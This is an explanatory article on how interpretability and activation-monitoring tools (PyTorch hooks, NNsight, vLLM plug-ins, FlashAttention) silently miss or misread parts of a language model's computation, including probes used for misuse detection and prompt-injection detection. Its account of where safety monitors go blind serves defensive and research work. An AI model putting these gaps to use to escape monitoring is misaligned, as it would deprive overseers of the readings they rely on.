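# Blind spots in interpretability tools: how parts of a model go unobserved without warning

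## How tools read a running model, and how they miss parts of it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. The numbers along the way are the model's activations. To work out what they encode, researchers need software that records them while the model runs. The software may miss some activations, often without warning. A blind spot is a part of the computation that a tool cannot record or did not record.

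Most of this software was developed for offline research, where a missing value spoils an experiment. The stakes are now higher because misuse monitoring and pre-release audits also rely on a model's internals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the activation probes that Google DeepMind runs in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch attempts at cyber misuse. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, and it adds little computation because the model has already produced them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar probe from the company Reflection AI. It reads activations at every token inside vLLM and SGLang, two inference engines, which are programs that serve a model to many users at high speed. Anthropic's April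 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers audits before release, has a section of "white-box analyses" that includes large-scale monitoring of activations. If a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, relies on such readings, a blind spot in the tool also leaves a gap in the argument.

### One token through one layer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. The following example traces the last token of the prompt "Paris is the capital of" through a single layer, assuming that each word is one token. It uses the steps that *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives for the common design in which each block normalises its input before using it.

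The vector that arrives at the layer is the *residual stream*, $h_p$, where $p$ is the token's position (here 5). In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, it has 2,560 entries. The layer first rescales it to a standard size, which gives the *normalised input*:

$$\bar h_p = \frac{h_p}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_{p,i}^2}} \odot \gamma$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries and $\gamma$ holds one learned scale per entry.

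Attention comes next, the only step in which information moves between tokens. Several attention heads work side by side, each with its own weight matrices. A head multiplies the normalised input by three of them to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*:

$$q_p = R_p(\bar h_p W_q), \qquad k_p = R_p(\bar h_p W_k), \qquad v_p = \bar h_p W_v$$

$R_p$ is a rotation that encodes the token's position. The head then compares the query of "of" with the key of every token up to and including itself. Each comparison yields an *attention score* $s_{pj}$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the *attention pattern* $a_{pj}$:

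$$s_{pj} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{pj} = \frac{e^{s_{pj}}}{\sum_{i \le p} e^{s_{pi}}}$$

The token "of" therefore has five scores and five weights per head. Over a whole prompt, the scores and the weights each form a grid whose size grows with the square of the prompt's length. At ten thousand tokens, each grid has a hundred million entries for every head in every layer, which is a good reason for fast software not to write it to memory.

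Each head uses its weights to sum the values into one vector, $\sum_j a_{pj} v_j$. The layer joins the vectors from all heads, multiplies the result by another matrix to get the *attention output* $o_p$, and adds this to the stream, giving $\hat h_p = h_p + o_p$. If a head puts most of its weight for "of" on "Paris", it carries information about Paris to the position from which the model must predict "France".

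The last part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token separately. It normalises the stream again, expands it into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each entry, and projects the result back down. In the simplest version:

$$u_p = \varphi(\mathrm{norm}(\hat h_p)\, W_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_p = u_p W_{\text{out}}, \qquad h_p^{\text{next}} = \hat h_p + m_p$$

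The entries of $u_p$ are the *MLP activations* and $m_p$ is the *MLP output*. The sum $h_p^{\text{next}}$ is the residual stream that enters the next layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "of" into a score for every possible next token.

So "the residual stream at layer 12" is ambiguous, because the stream has one value before attention, another between attention and the MLP, and a third at the end of the layer. Even careful documentation can get these locations wrong. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a reference page for a widely used interpretability library, lists the name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once for the attention output ($o_p$ above) and once for the residual stream after attention ($\hat h_p$). The two have the same shape but differ by $h_p$.

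### Modules, hooks and kernels

Many language models run on PyTorch, a Python framework that divides a model's code into modules, such as an attention block, an MLP, or the layer that contains both. Each module does its computation in a function named `forward`. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module, and PyTorch runs it whenever the program calls that module. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, a call first runs the hooks for the module's input, then `forward`, then the hooks for its output. Hooks therefore receive a module's input and output, but not the values `forward` computes in between, unless a module inside it produces them.

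PyTorch runs the hooks only when a program calls the module itself. If the program calls `forward` directly, it gets the module's ordinary output but no readings. A comment in PyTorch's source code, in a copy hosted by Gemfury, warns that doing this "silently ignores" the hooks.

A hook can also change the model's computation. If it returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the original; if it returns nothing, the computation continues as before. Probes only read values, while steering methods change them. In an example from *Origami* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), the program reads the hidden state at layer 12, compares it with a stored direction, and adds a "refusal" vector at layers 15 to 23 if the two are similar enough. If a hook that only reads values fails to run, some data will be missing. If the hook was meant to change a value, the model's behaviour stays the same,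 and a researcher may conclude that the value has no influence.

Reading a model's internals can also change its output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, placed recording points throughout a layer of the small model Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Most left the output identical to the last bit. Recording the queries and keys changed it slightly when the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, because the GPU had to round and write out a number that it would otherwise have carried straight into the next operation. The difference disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

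What a hook can read depends on how the model's Python code is executed on the GPU. The GPU does the arithmetic by running kernels, small programs that each carry out one or more operations. In eager execution, Python runs the model's code line by line and launches kernels as it goes. Hooks then run as written and can read the values that pass between modules, because those values are stored in GPU memory.

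Inference engines avoid this arrangement because it is slow. They use fused kernels, which do several operations at once and discard the intermediate values, and they record whole sequences of kernels to replay later without Python. Blum and colleagues measured the slowdown from returning to eager execution. Steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the average time between output tokens by 154% with the research library NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, both of which rely on eager execution. Their own system, which keeps the replay, added 1.2%. Companies are unlikely to serve a popular model at several times the cost just to make hooks work, so the tools have to work with the faster engines.

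### Four faults

A tool can miss part of the computation in four ways.

- **The GPU never stores the value.** FlashAttention, a fused kernel that vLLM and SGLang use by default, computes attention scores in small blocks and discards them, so the full grid never reaches main memory.
- **The hook never runs.** When an engine replays a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations, it bypasses Python hooks, as Khatri (2026) notes in *Undercurrent*, a description of a library for running probes inside vLLM.
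- **The reading comes from a different computation.** In vLLM's version of Llama, a simple hook on a layer's output picks up the MLP output where the researcher expects the residual stream.
- **The reading gets lost, or tied to the wrong input.** An engine stacks tokens from many users' requests into one tensor and reshuffles them at every step, so a tool that loses track of the rows can credit one user's activations to another.

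Any of these would be an ordinary bug if the program stopped with an error. The failure is silent when the program finishes normally and gives the researcher no sign that anything is missing or wrong.

Counting the readings will reveal a missing value or an idle hook, but not the vLLM mix-up, because no reading is missing. The MLP output and the residual stream are vectors of the same length, so a probe built for one will also run on the other and return a score that looks normal. Khatri puts the relative error at "order one", meaning the error is about as large as the quantity itself.

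Loss under load is easy to miss because the readings that remain are correct. Khatri attached a deliberately slow probe to GPT-2, with a queue that held four readings. When the queue was full, the library discarded the oldest reading. The probe processed only 479 of 1,008 activations, but text generation did not slow down. The loss showed up in the library's metrics because the library counts the readings it discards. Without that count, the metrics would not have shown that the probe's verdicts were based on less than half of the activations.

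Whether a tool warns users when it misses part of a model depends partly on its author. *Notes on compilation* describes how graphpatch compiles each module to expose the values inside. If compilation fails, the library wraps the module as a closed box, and users can change only its inputs, outputs and stored parameters. By default it does this without a message because, the author explains, PyTorch's compiler is in a rough state. Khatri's library instead stops with an error if a layer returns an output of unexpected form. Blum and colleagues wrote a kernel that exports large attention scores. If its buffer overflows, the request continues, but a flag marks the output as incomplete.

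### Recomputable or lost

A value that a tool missed can sometimes be recomputed, because every step in the layer above is a fixed function of the residual stream and the weights. Someone who saved $h_p$ for all tokens at the input to a layer can rerun the equations to get the queries, the attention pattern, the MLP activations and everything else the tool skipped.

Qasim and colleagues tested this for keys and values, which engines normally keep in a large cache. Across six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, they recomputed both from the residual stream and found no error in layers with full attention. Thirty tokens of output were the same with and without the cache. They report one exception. In layers where attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, the values can still be recomputed exactly, but recomputing the keys also requires the token's position within the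 window. This affects 29 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers.

The condition "for all tokens" is easy to overlook. The attention score between "of" and "Paris" depends on the key of "Paris", which is computed from the residual stream at "Paris". Many probes need only the last token's vector, but a tool that saves only that vector does not save enough to rebuild the attention pattern.

A researcher who has the exact tokens and weights can also run the whole model again to recover its internal state. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* to train monitors that predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors trained on the state from the rerun performed almost identically to monitors trained on the state from the original run. Their similar accuracy does not show that every activation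 matched.

Monitoring was less accurate when the replay matched the original run less closely. Oldfield and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On Gemma 4 31B, a monitor scored 0.97 with the original run, 0.96 with the same words in a different chat format, and 0.87 with a paraphrase of the prompt.

A value is lost if something needed to recompute it is also gone, for example because nobody kept the tokens or because the developer has since updated the weights and deleted the old ones. A value can also be lost because there is no time to recompute it. An auditor who examines last month's transcripts has time to run the model again, but there is no time to do so when a probe must stop a response before the next token. In that case, a dropped reading is lost even if everything needed to recompute it is still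 on disk.

### Unrecorded or not understood

Even when a tool records a value perfectly, its user can fail to extract the information they want from it. Khatri trained simple probes to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's residual stream, using the same library to collect the training data and to run the finished probes, so that both steps read the same tensor. On 300 held-out comments, half of them toxic, the probes were right 74% to 78% of the time, depending on the layer, even though nothing was missing from the record at the site they read. Kramár and colleagues found the same problem at a larger scale. Their probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, although the activations were just as available.

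Both cases called for better training data or a better probe, and better recording would not have helped. When a fused kernel discards a value, researchers need to change the kernel or do a second run. The two problems are easy to confuse when a search finds nothing. If researchers report that they found no sign of deception in a model's activations, there may have been none. But the signal may also have been in a vector that they recorded and could not interpret, or in one that their tool never captured, and only the last of these is a blind spot.

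## What module hooks reach and what stays inside the module

A hook attaches to a module, so what it can read depends on how the programmer divided the model's code into modules. Two models can do the same arithmetic but expose different values to hooks if one runs its activation function as a module and the other runs it as a line of ordinary Python. Poupart (2025) points out in *TDHook* that most interpretability frameworks rely on PyTorch's hooks at their core, so most of them share this limit.

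### What a hook receives

PyTorch runs an output hook after a module's `forward` finishes, and passes it the module and the module's input and output. The MLP below shows what the hook doesn't receive. This MLP follows the gated design of the Llama and Qwen models, which multiplies two projections of the input, then projects the result back down.

```python
class MLP(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, d, n):
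        super().__init__()
        self.gate_proj = nn.Linear(d, n)
        self.up_proj = nn.Linear(d, n)
        self.down_proj = nn.Linear(n, d)

    def forward(self, x):
        gate = self.gate_proj(x)
        act = F.silu(gate)
        up = self.up_proj(x)
        neurons = act * up
        return self.down_proj(neurons)
```

Each `nn.Linear` is a module that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. `F.silu` is a plain function that turns each entry $z$ into $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

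| Value | Where a hook can read it |
|---|---|
| `x` | input of the MLP, of `gate_proj` and of `up_proj` |
| `gate` | output of `gate_proj` |
| `act` | nowhere |
| `up` | output of `up_proj` |
| `neurons` | input of `down_proj` |
| returned value | output of `down_proj` and of the MLP |

Hooks can read every value in the table except `act`. A plain function produces `act` and a plain multiplication uses it, so it never enters or leaves a module. The multiplication produces `neurons`, the MLP activations, which go straight into `down_proj`, where a hook can read them. So a hook misses a value only if no module takes it as input or returns it as output. If the programmer had created a module with `nn.SiLU()` and called that instead of `F.silu`, hooks could read every value in the table, and the numbers would be the same.

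Missing `act` does little harm if the researcher knows about it, because they can recompute it by applying SiLU to the recorded `gate`. It matters more in a broad search, where a researcher attaches a hook to every module and assumes the recordings cover the whole model.

Calling a module's `forward` method directly silently skips the module's hooks. If the last line were `return self.down_proj.forward(neurons)`, hooks couldn't read `neurons` either.

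Code can also use a module's weights without calling the module. In *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user attached a hook to `self_attn.out_proj`, the last projection in the attention block of PyTorch's built-in transformer. The model gave valid output but the hook never ran, probably because PyTorch's attention code passes the projection's weight matrix to a plain function. Someone who tried the code at first thought the hook had worked, because they saw a line printed by the same function, which the user had also attached to a second module. If the function had printed its module's name, it would have been clear which module the line came from.

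Even a hook that runs may receive less than the module did. By default, PyTorch passes a hook the module's positional arguments but not its keyword arguments, according to PyTorch's reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. If a layer calls its MLP as `self.mlp(x=h)`, the hook gets the output but an empty input. A script that tries to use the missing vector will crash, but one that saves whatever it receives will save the empty input without an error.

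Anyone who controls the model's code can avoid most of this. Yu and colleagues built a module called HookPoint that copies its input to a buffer and returns it unchanged. Adding one takes two lines of code, one to create it and one to pass a tensor through it. A HookPoint placed after `F.silu` would make `act` a module output like any other. However, someone has to edit the model and know in advance which value is missing.

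### Modules that hooks cannot enter

Some modules run outside Python, so a researcher cannot simply add a line to them. Hooks can fail in two ways with TorchScript, PyTorch's older system for compiling a model into a form that runs without Python, depending on whether they are added before or after compiling. In *Register_forward_hook is not supported on ScriptModules*, another thread on the PyTorch forum, a user tried to add a hook to a module that was already in TorchScript form and got an error. The reply attaches a hook to an ordinary module, compiles the module and calls the compiled copy. The hook's message no longer appears, and there is no error.

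The reply dates from around PyTorch 1.2, and PyTorch has changed TorchScript since. Support in other tools is still poor. In 2026, the *FAQ* for Captum, Meta's library for working out which inputs a model's output depends on, still rules out every hook-based method on TorchScript models. Anyone who compiles a model after attaching hooks should check that the hooks run in the installed version of PyTorch.

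Extensions written in C++ or CUDA limit hooks in a different way. PyTorch's built-in LSTM, a type of recurrent network, computes several gates at every step in compiled code. A hook on the LSTM returns its true input and output but not the gates. According to notes in Captum's source code, the library cannot access the sigmoid and tanh operations inside. The workaround given there is to write a custom LSTM with TorchScript, which is awkward given the FAQ's guidance on TorchScript and hooks.

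A script that looks up a gate by name will stop with an error, because no module has that name, but a script that loops over all the modules and hooks each one will finish without an error and record no gates. The same is true of the intermediate values in any layer that runs its computation in a compiled extension, including the fused attention kernels covered in the next section.

Custom model code is a milder case. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download a model's own Python files along with its weights. These files usually consist of ordinary PyTorch modules, so hooks work. NDIF, the research project behind NNsight, says that NNsight is also compatible with custom architectures. But if the files use a plain activation function or call `forward` directly, hooks will miss values without warning, as in the MLP above.

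Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023), who developed the TorchLens library, list the lack of a universal naming convention among the drawbacks of hooks. A tool written for Llama may look for `mlp.down_proj` in a model whose author called the same matrix `w2`. Requesting the exact name raises an error. Searching by pattern is riskier because it can miss a module without raising one. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, give a simplified example that loops over a model's modules and attaches a hook wherever the name looks like that of an attention block. The loop skips any attention block with an unfamiliar name, so a model that mixes two kinds of attention could end up with hooks on only half its layers.

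### Attribution rules that depend on modules

Besides causing missing readings, module boundaries can change the results of some attribution tools. These tools divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs, and several do so by replacing the gradient at each activation function with their own rule. They apply the rule through hooks, so it has no effect on activation functions that aren't modules.

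The simplest example is guided backpropagation, which passes gradients backwards through the network and lets only non-negative ones through at each ReLU. According to Captum's documentation, "gradients are not overridden appropriately" if the model calls ReLU as a plain function. The method then uses the ordinary gradient at those points, so if every ReLU is called this way, the user gets an ordinary gradient map labelled as guided backpropagation.

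The FAQ gives the same warning for Deconvolution, DeepLift and DeepLiftShap, but the warning is partly out of date for DeepLift. In addition to using module hooks, the current source code now intercepts calls to common functions, including ReLU, GELU, softmax, multiplication and matrix multiplication, and applies DeepLift's rule to them. Any function it doesn't intercept runs as usual, with no warning that the rule was skipped.

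SiLU is not on the list, nor is `nn.SiLU` among the modules that DeepLift supports, although Llama-style models use it in every layer. The size of the error is easy to work out for a toy model that consists of a single SiLU. DeepLift compares an input $z$ with a baseline $z_0$ and uses the slope between the two points:

$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z_0)}{z - z_0}$$

With $z = 2$ and $z_0 = 0$, SiLU rises from 0 to 1.76, so the slope is 0.88 and the input should get credit for 1.76. The ordinary gradient at $z = 2$ is 1.09. If Captum falls back on that gradient, the input gets $2 \times 1.09 = 2.18$, which is 24% too much. Captum has an option, off by default, to return the difference between the total credit and the actual change in output, which here is 0.42.

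Captum handles reused modules inconsistently. If a model calls the same activation module twice, its DeepLift implementation stops with an error that gives the likely cause. Captum's layer attribution methods generally return a result for the last call only, so the user gets a number that looks complete but covers only one of the module's two uses.

### Reading inside `forward`

An ordinary NNsight trace, like a hook, reaches only the inputs and outputs of modules. NNsight's documentation describes the library's `.source` feature as tracing into a module's `forward`. The feature works from the function's Python text and gives each call in it a name. When the model reaches a call, the researcher's code can read or replace the call's inputs and outputs. In the MLP above, `F.silu(gate)` is such a call, so the researcher can access `act` without editing the model. Printing `module.source` shows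 the available names.

Source tracing can follow a call into another Python function, because that function has its own source code, but it can't follow a call into compiled code. In Hugging Face's models, for example, the attention block often calls `scaled_dot_product_attention`, a PyTorch function that takes queries, keys and values and returns a weighted sum of the values. Source tracing can read the inputs and output of this call. It can't read the attention scores, which exist only while the compiled code runs, because that code has no Python lines to attach names to.

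The graphpatch library compiles the model instead and reaches the same values. It names each tensor operation by where it occurs, so an addition inside a module called `foo` is named `foo.add`.

NNsight does raise an error for one common mistake, reading values out of order. The researcher's code runs in step with the model, so it has to read values in the order the model computes them. NDIF's *nnsight best practices* gives the example of a script that fails because it reads layer 2 before layer 1. The rule is inconvenient, but it prevents such a script from silently returning the wrong layer.

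### What current tools expose

Yu and colleagues compared several of these tools with their own library, DMI-Lib. Hugging Face's built-in options returned hidden states (the residual stream between layers) and logits (the scores for the next token). They did not return queries, keys, values, MLP activations, or the residual stream at points inside a layer. PyTorch hooks, NNsight and DMI-Lib covered all of these.

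Some newer tools run inside vLLM and offer fewer sites in exchange for speed. The open-source plug-in vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. Ko and colleagues' vLLM Hook v1 comes with three components, which capture hidden states, capture queries and keys, and steer the model by changing hidden states. Blum and colleagues say that Origami offers eight sites per layer, though the list in their appendix has nine.

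| Tool | What it exposes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face built-in outputs | hidden states, attention weights, logits | queries, keys, values, MLP activations |
| PyTorch hooks | input and output of every module that the program calls | values that pass only between plain functions |
| NNsight | the same, plus calls inside `forward` | steps inside compiled code |
| DMI-Lib | any tensor in the model's PyTorch code | steps inside fused kernels |
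| vLLM-Lens | residual stream | everything else |
| vLLM Hook v1 | hidden states, queries, keys | value vectors, MLP activations |
| Origami | nine listed sites, among them large attention scores | MLP activations |

Origami's list of supported locations includes the input and output of the MLP but no point between the MLP's two projections, where `neurons` would be, even though the paper's main text mentions activation functions as supported. Users can register their own kernels, but someone who relied on the published list could not read any MLP neurons.

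A broad label such as "queries and keys" can also refer to two versions of these vectors, before and after the rotation that encodes a token's position. In Hugging Face's Llama code, plain functions perform the rotation and use the result, so PyTorch hooks reach only the unrotated version. In vLLM, attention is a module that receives the rotated vectors, and the example in *vLLM Hook v1* reads them there. Origami lists the two versions as separate sites. Both versions have the same shape, so a researcher who computes attention scores from the unrotated vectors will get a plausible but wrong pattern.

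Tools also differ in which tokens they cover. Yu and colleagues found that a vLLM 0.17 feature, which exports hidden states to help a smaller model draft text, works only while the engine processes the prompt, so it gives no readings for the tokens the model writes. Ko and colleagues let users choose the tokens in a configuration file, but their printed example saves only the last token's query, which is enough to see where that token attends but not where earlier tokens did.

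### Where researchers read

Before choosing Origami's sites, Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods that read or change a model's internals, and sorted them into ten representative designs. If we count each method under its design, 12 of the 20 work on the hidden state after the MLP. Four read attention scores. Two act on the router in a mixture-of-experts model, the part that decides which sub-networks process a token. One acts on the queries, keys and values, one acts after either the MLP or the attention block, and none works on MLP activations.

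Researchers seem to favor the values that are easy to access. Seven of the 20 methods only read values. Three of them use the hidden state and four use attention scores, and Hugging Face's library returns both without a hook if the user sets an option. Attention scores are the hardest of these values to get from a fast inference engine such as vLLM, so their popularity is easier to explain if researchers work in Hugging Face's library.

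A researcher with access to every tensor in the model might well still choose the hidden state. Every earlier block has added its output to it, and every later layer starts from it, so one reading covers a lot of the computation. A steering vector added there also reaches all the later layers. A count of published methods therefore can't show whether researchers chose this site for convenience or for these advantages. Twenty methods, collected to guide the design of a serving system, are also too few to represent the whole field.

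Recording at finer sites is useful. Yu and colleagues recorded every attention head of Qwen3-0.6B on a 17-token sentence about John and Mary. One head in layer 2 linked each repeated name to its first appearance, and one in layer 19 sent nearly all its attention to the first word. Other researchers had already described both patterns, so this shows only that such heads are easy to find once the data exist. The hidden state after each layer contains the sum of the heads' outputs, but not which head attended to which word.

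A better test would follow one site over time and check whether more researchers used it after a tool made it accessible. The closest evidence so far concerns model size. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) surveys the machine learning literature and reports a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. The paper attributes the gap to poor access, which NNsight is meant to improve, but large models are also expensive to run, and that alone could keep many researchers away.

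## Fused kernels and the values they never store

Fused kernels compute some values on the GPU without writing them to main memory, so a researcher cannot read those values even by editing the model's Python code. The main example is attention weights, which four of the 20 methods surveyed by Blum and colleagues read. Fused kernels also hide values computed inside the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and the layers of a state-space model.

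### Why fusion saves time and memory

A GPU has one large, slow memory and many small, fast ones. On Nvidia's A100, main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and transfers up to 2 TB per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors also has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is roughly ten times faster. An ordinary kernel reads its inputs from main memory, does its arithmetic and writes the result back. For simple operations, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

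The MLP in the previous section shows the saving on a small scale. It computes `act = F.silu(gate)` and then `neurons = act * up`. With one kernel for each step, the GPU makes five transfers per entry: it reads `gate`, writes `act`, reads `act` and `up`, and writes `neurons`. A fused kernel needs only three, because `act` never leaves the chip. A tool that forces the GPU to store `act` loses some of the time saved and may slightly change the model's numbers.

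Attention gains much more from fusion because its grid of scores is so large. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested their kernel on GPT-2 medium with 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 16 heads, one layer has 1.07 billion scores, which take up 2.1 GB at two bytes each, while the A100 has about 20 MB of on-chip memory. A standard implementation writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to combine them with the values. Over the forward and backward passes, it moved 40.3 GB and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds, despite doing 13% more arithmetic. The extra memory it needs grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically.

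### The running softmax

FlashAttention computes exact attention, apart from rounding, without ever holding a full row of weights. For one query with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the output is a ratio of two sums:

$$O = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A kernel can build up both sums as it works through the keys block by block. But the exponentials can overflow, since $e^{89}$ is too large for a 32-bit float. The kernel therefore subtracts the largest score, $m$, from every score. This multiplies both sums by $e^{-m}$, which cancels in the ratio.

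The largest score can rise when a new block arrives. The kernel then rescales the old sums to match the new maximum. For block $b$:

$$m_b = \max\Big(m_{b-1},\ \max_{j \in b} s_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_b = e^{m_{b-1} - m_b}$$

$$l_b = \alpha_b\, l_{b-1} + \sum_{j \in b} e^{s_j - m_b}, \qquad O_b = \alpha_b\, O_{b-1} + \sum_{j \in b} e^{s_j - m_b}\, v_j$$

The kernel starts with $m_0 = -\infty$, $l_0 = 0$ and $O_0 = 0$. After the last block, $T$, it divides once and takes one logarithm:

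$$O = \frac{O_T}{l_T}, \qquad L = m_T + \log l_T$$

Suppose a query has scores 2 and 1 in the first block and 3 and 0 in the second, and the four values are the scalars 1, 0, 2 and 4.

| | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum $m$ | 2 | 3 |
| Rescaling factor $\alpha$ | 0 | $e^{-1} = 0.368$ |
| Exponentials in this block | 1 and 0.368 | 1 and 0.050 |
| Sum $l$ | 1.368 | $0.368 \times 1.368 + 1.050 = 1.553$ |
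| Unnormalised output | $1 \times 1 + 0.368 \times 0 = 1$ | $0.368 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + 0.050 \times 4 = 2.567$ |

The output is $2.567 / 1.553 = 1.653$, and $L = 3 + \log 1.553 = 3.440$. (The algorithm printed by Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, inverts the rescaling factor in the output step. Anyone who copies that line will get 3.166 here.)

The attention weights are $a_j = e^{s_j - L}$, or 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032. None of these four numbers appears in the table. Halfway through, the kernel held 1 and 0.368 for the first two keys. Dividing these values by their sum would give the first key 73% of the attention, but its final share is 24%. So even a tool that could read on-chip memory during the calculation would get intermediate values instead of the final weights.

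The kernel writes only $O$ and $L$ to main memory, and these are not enough to recover the weights. Weights of 0, 0.1735, 0.8265 and 0 would also give an output of 1.653, but they would give a very different picture of which tokens mattered. The kernel saves $L$ for the backward pass, so an inference engine, which doesn't run one, may discard $L$ as well.

Newer kernels handle the maximum differently. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 skips the rescaling step when a new block does not raise the maximum. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) presents a variant with a fixed shift. If a kernel subtracted 2 from every score in the example, the sum would be 4.221 instead of 1.553, but $L$ would still be $2 + \log 4.221 = 3.440$. A tool that relies on $L$ will therefore keep working when the kernel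 changes, but one that relies on $m$ or $l$ can break.

### Switching to slower attention

The simplest way to get the attention weights is to run the model with an attention implementation that stores them, which Hugging Face's Transformers library calls "eager" attention. The name is confusing because a model can run in eager execution, line by line in Python, and still call a fused attention kernel.

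According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the default is SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function, which chooses the fastest kernel available on Nvidia GPUs. Users can choose eager attention when they load a model, or switch to it later with `set_attn_implementation("eager")`.

If a user requests the weights without switching to eager attention, the current SDPA code logs a warning that it does not support `output_attentions=True` and recommends switching. It then returns the normal attention output, with `None` in place of the weights. It logs the warning only once, so in a job that processes thousands of prompts, the warning appears only near the start of the log.

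Requesting attention weights can also cause an error. Chatterbox, a text-to-speech program that always requests them, has stopped with a `ValueError` under SDPA. In older versions of Transformers, according to documentation preserved in GitLink's copy of *Add support for sdpa*, the request triggered a warning and an automatic fallback to eager attention. The same script could therefore return weights on an old installation and `None` on a new one.

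*Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, a code change recorded on SemanticDiff, describes a bug in the fallback that affected Llama's attention mask when a user requested the attention weights. The developers fixed it and added tests to check that SDPA and eager attention give matching outputs in that case.

A model can return `None` even when the kernel has not discarded the attention weights. In version 5 of Transformers, the image-and-text model CLIP did this because its code failed to pass the weights on, according to SemanticDiff's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*. The library's documentation is little help in diagnosing the cause, since the standard entry in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* lists attention weights as "returned when `output_attentions=True` is passed" and does not mention the attention implementation.

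Sometimes the GPU stores the full grid, but the user still cannot get it. SemanticDiff's *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA when key/value head_dim > 256* describes such a case in Gemma 4. The model's full-attention layers use vectors too long for the fused kernels, so SDPA silently switched to a basic kernel that wrote every score to memory. This caused long prompts to fail for lack of memory. Users still could not see the scores, because SDPA returns only the attention output.

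Eager attention uses a lot of memory on long prompts. The Transformers library returns one tensor of attention weights per layer, with an entry for every head and every pair of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so at two bytes per entry the attention weights for a 1,000-token prompt take up 2 GB. At 10,000 tokens they take up 205 GB, more than twice the memory of the largest A100. Researchers can read a few layers at a time or use shorter prompts, but a study that uses only short prompts has no evidence about attention over long ones.

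Yu and colleagues encountered both the missing attention grid and the difficulty of storing it. Their recording points could reach every site in their table except the attention scores and the attention pattern, which were unavailable because vLLM was using FlashAttention or a similar library, FlashInfer. Those two sites remained out of reach when the model ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

They then switched to eager attention, which made both sites readable, and measured how much recording slowed the model as it processed prompts. Recording at all 325 points added 575% to 726% to the running time, while recording a small set without attention patterns added 13% to 32%. The bottleneck was the connection between the GPU and the host computer, which could not carry the data as fast as the model produced it. The full set also included many other values, and the test did not measure the attention patterns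 separately, so the patterns may account for only part of the difference.

Switching also means the attention weights come from a slightly different calculation. When developers added a choice of attention implementations to the protein model ESMFold2, they compared each one with the original code. SDPA matched it exactly, but eager attention differed by up to 0.0013, according to the change record on SemanticDiff. The developers used random model weights, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the difference would be in a trained model.

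These limits also apply to interpretability libraries. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a wrapper around NNsight that can read and change attention weights, but only with eager attention. The wrapper finds the weights by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, so a new release that renames the variable can break it. It checks that each row of weights sums to one, which would catch many such mistakes.

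### Recomputing from queries and keys

The score between two tokens depends on one query and one key, so anyone who saves those vectors can compute it later. FlashAttention already does this in training. On the backward pass, it recomputes the attention weights from the queries, the keys and the saved normalising values, because this is faster than reading stored weights.

Queries and keys also take up much less space than the weights. For one head with 128-entry vectors, a 10,000-token prompt has 2.56 million numbers in its queries and keys. The grid has about 50 million weights, even without the half that is always zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Many models share each set of keys among several heads, which reduces the storage further.

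vLLM Hook v1 takes this approach. It saves queries and keys while the fused kernel runs as usual, and a separate analysis step recomputes the weights. One of the examples that Ko and colleagues give is Attention Tracker, a method for detecting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It measures how much attention selected heads pay to the original instructions, and a low score suggests an attack. The example configuration, which saves only the last token's query, is for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and lists 41 heads in 13 layers. If an attack leaves its trace in another head, or at an earlier token, the analysis will miss it.

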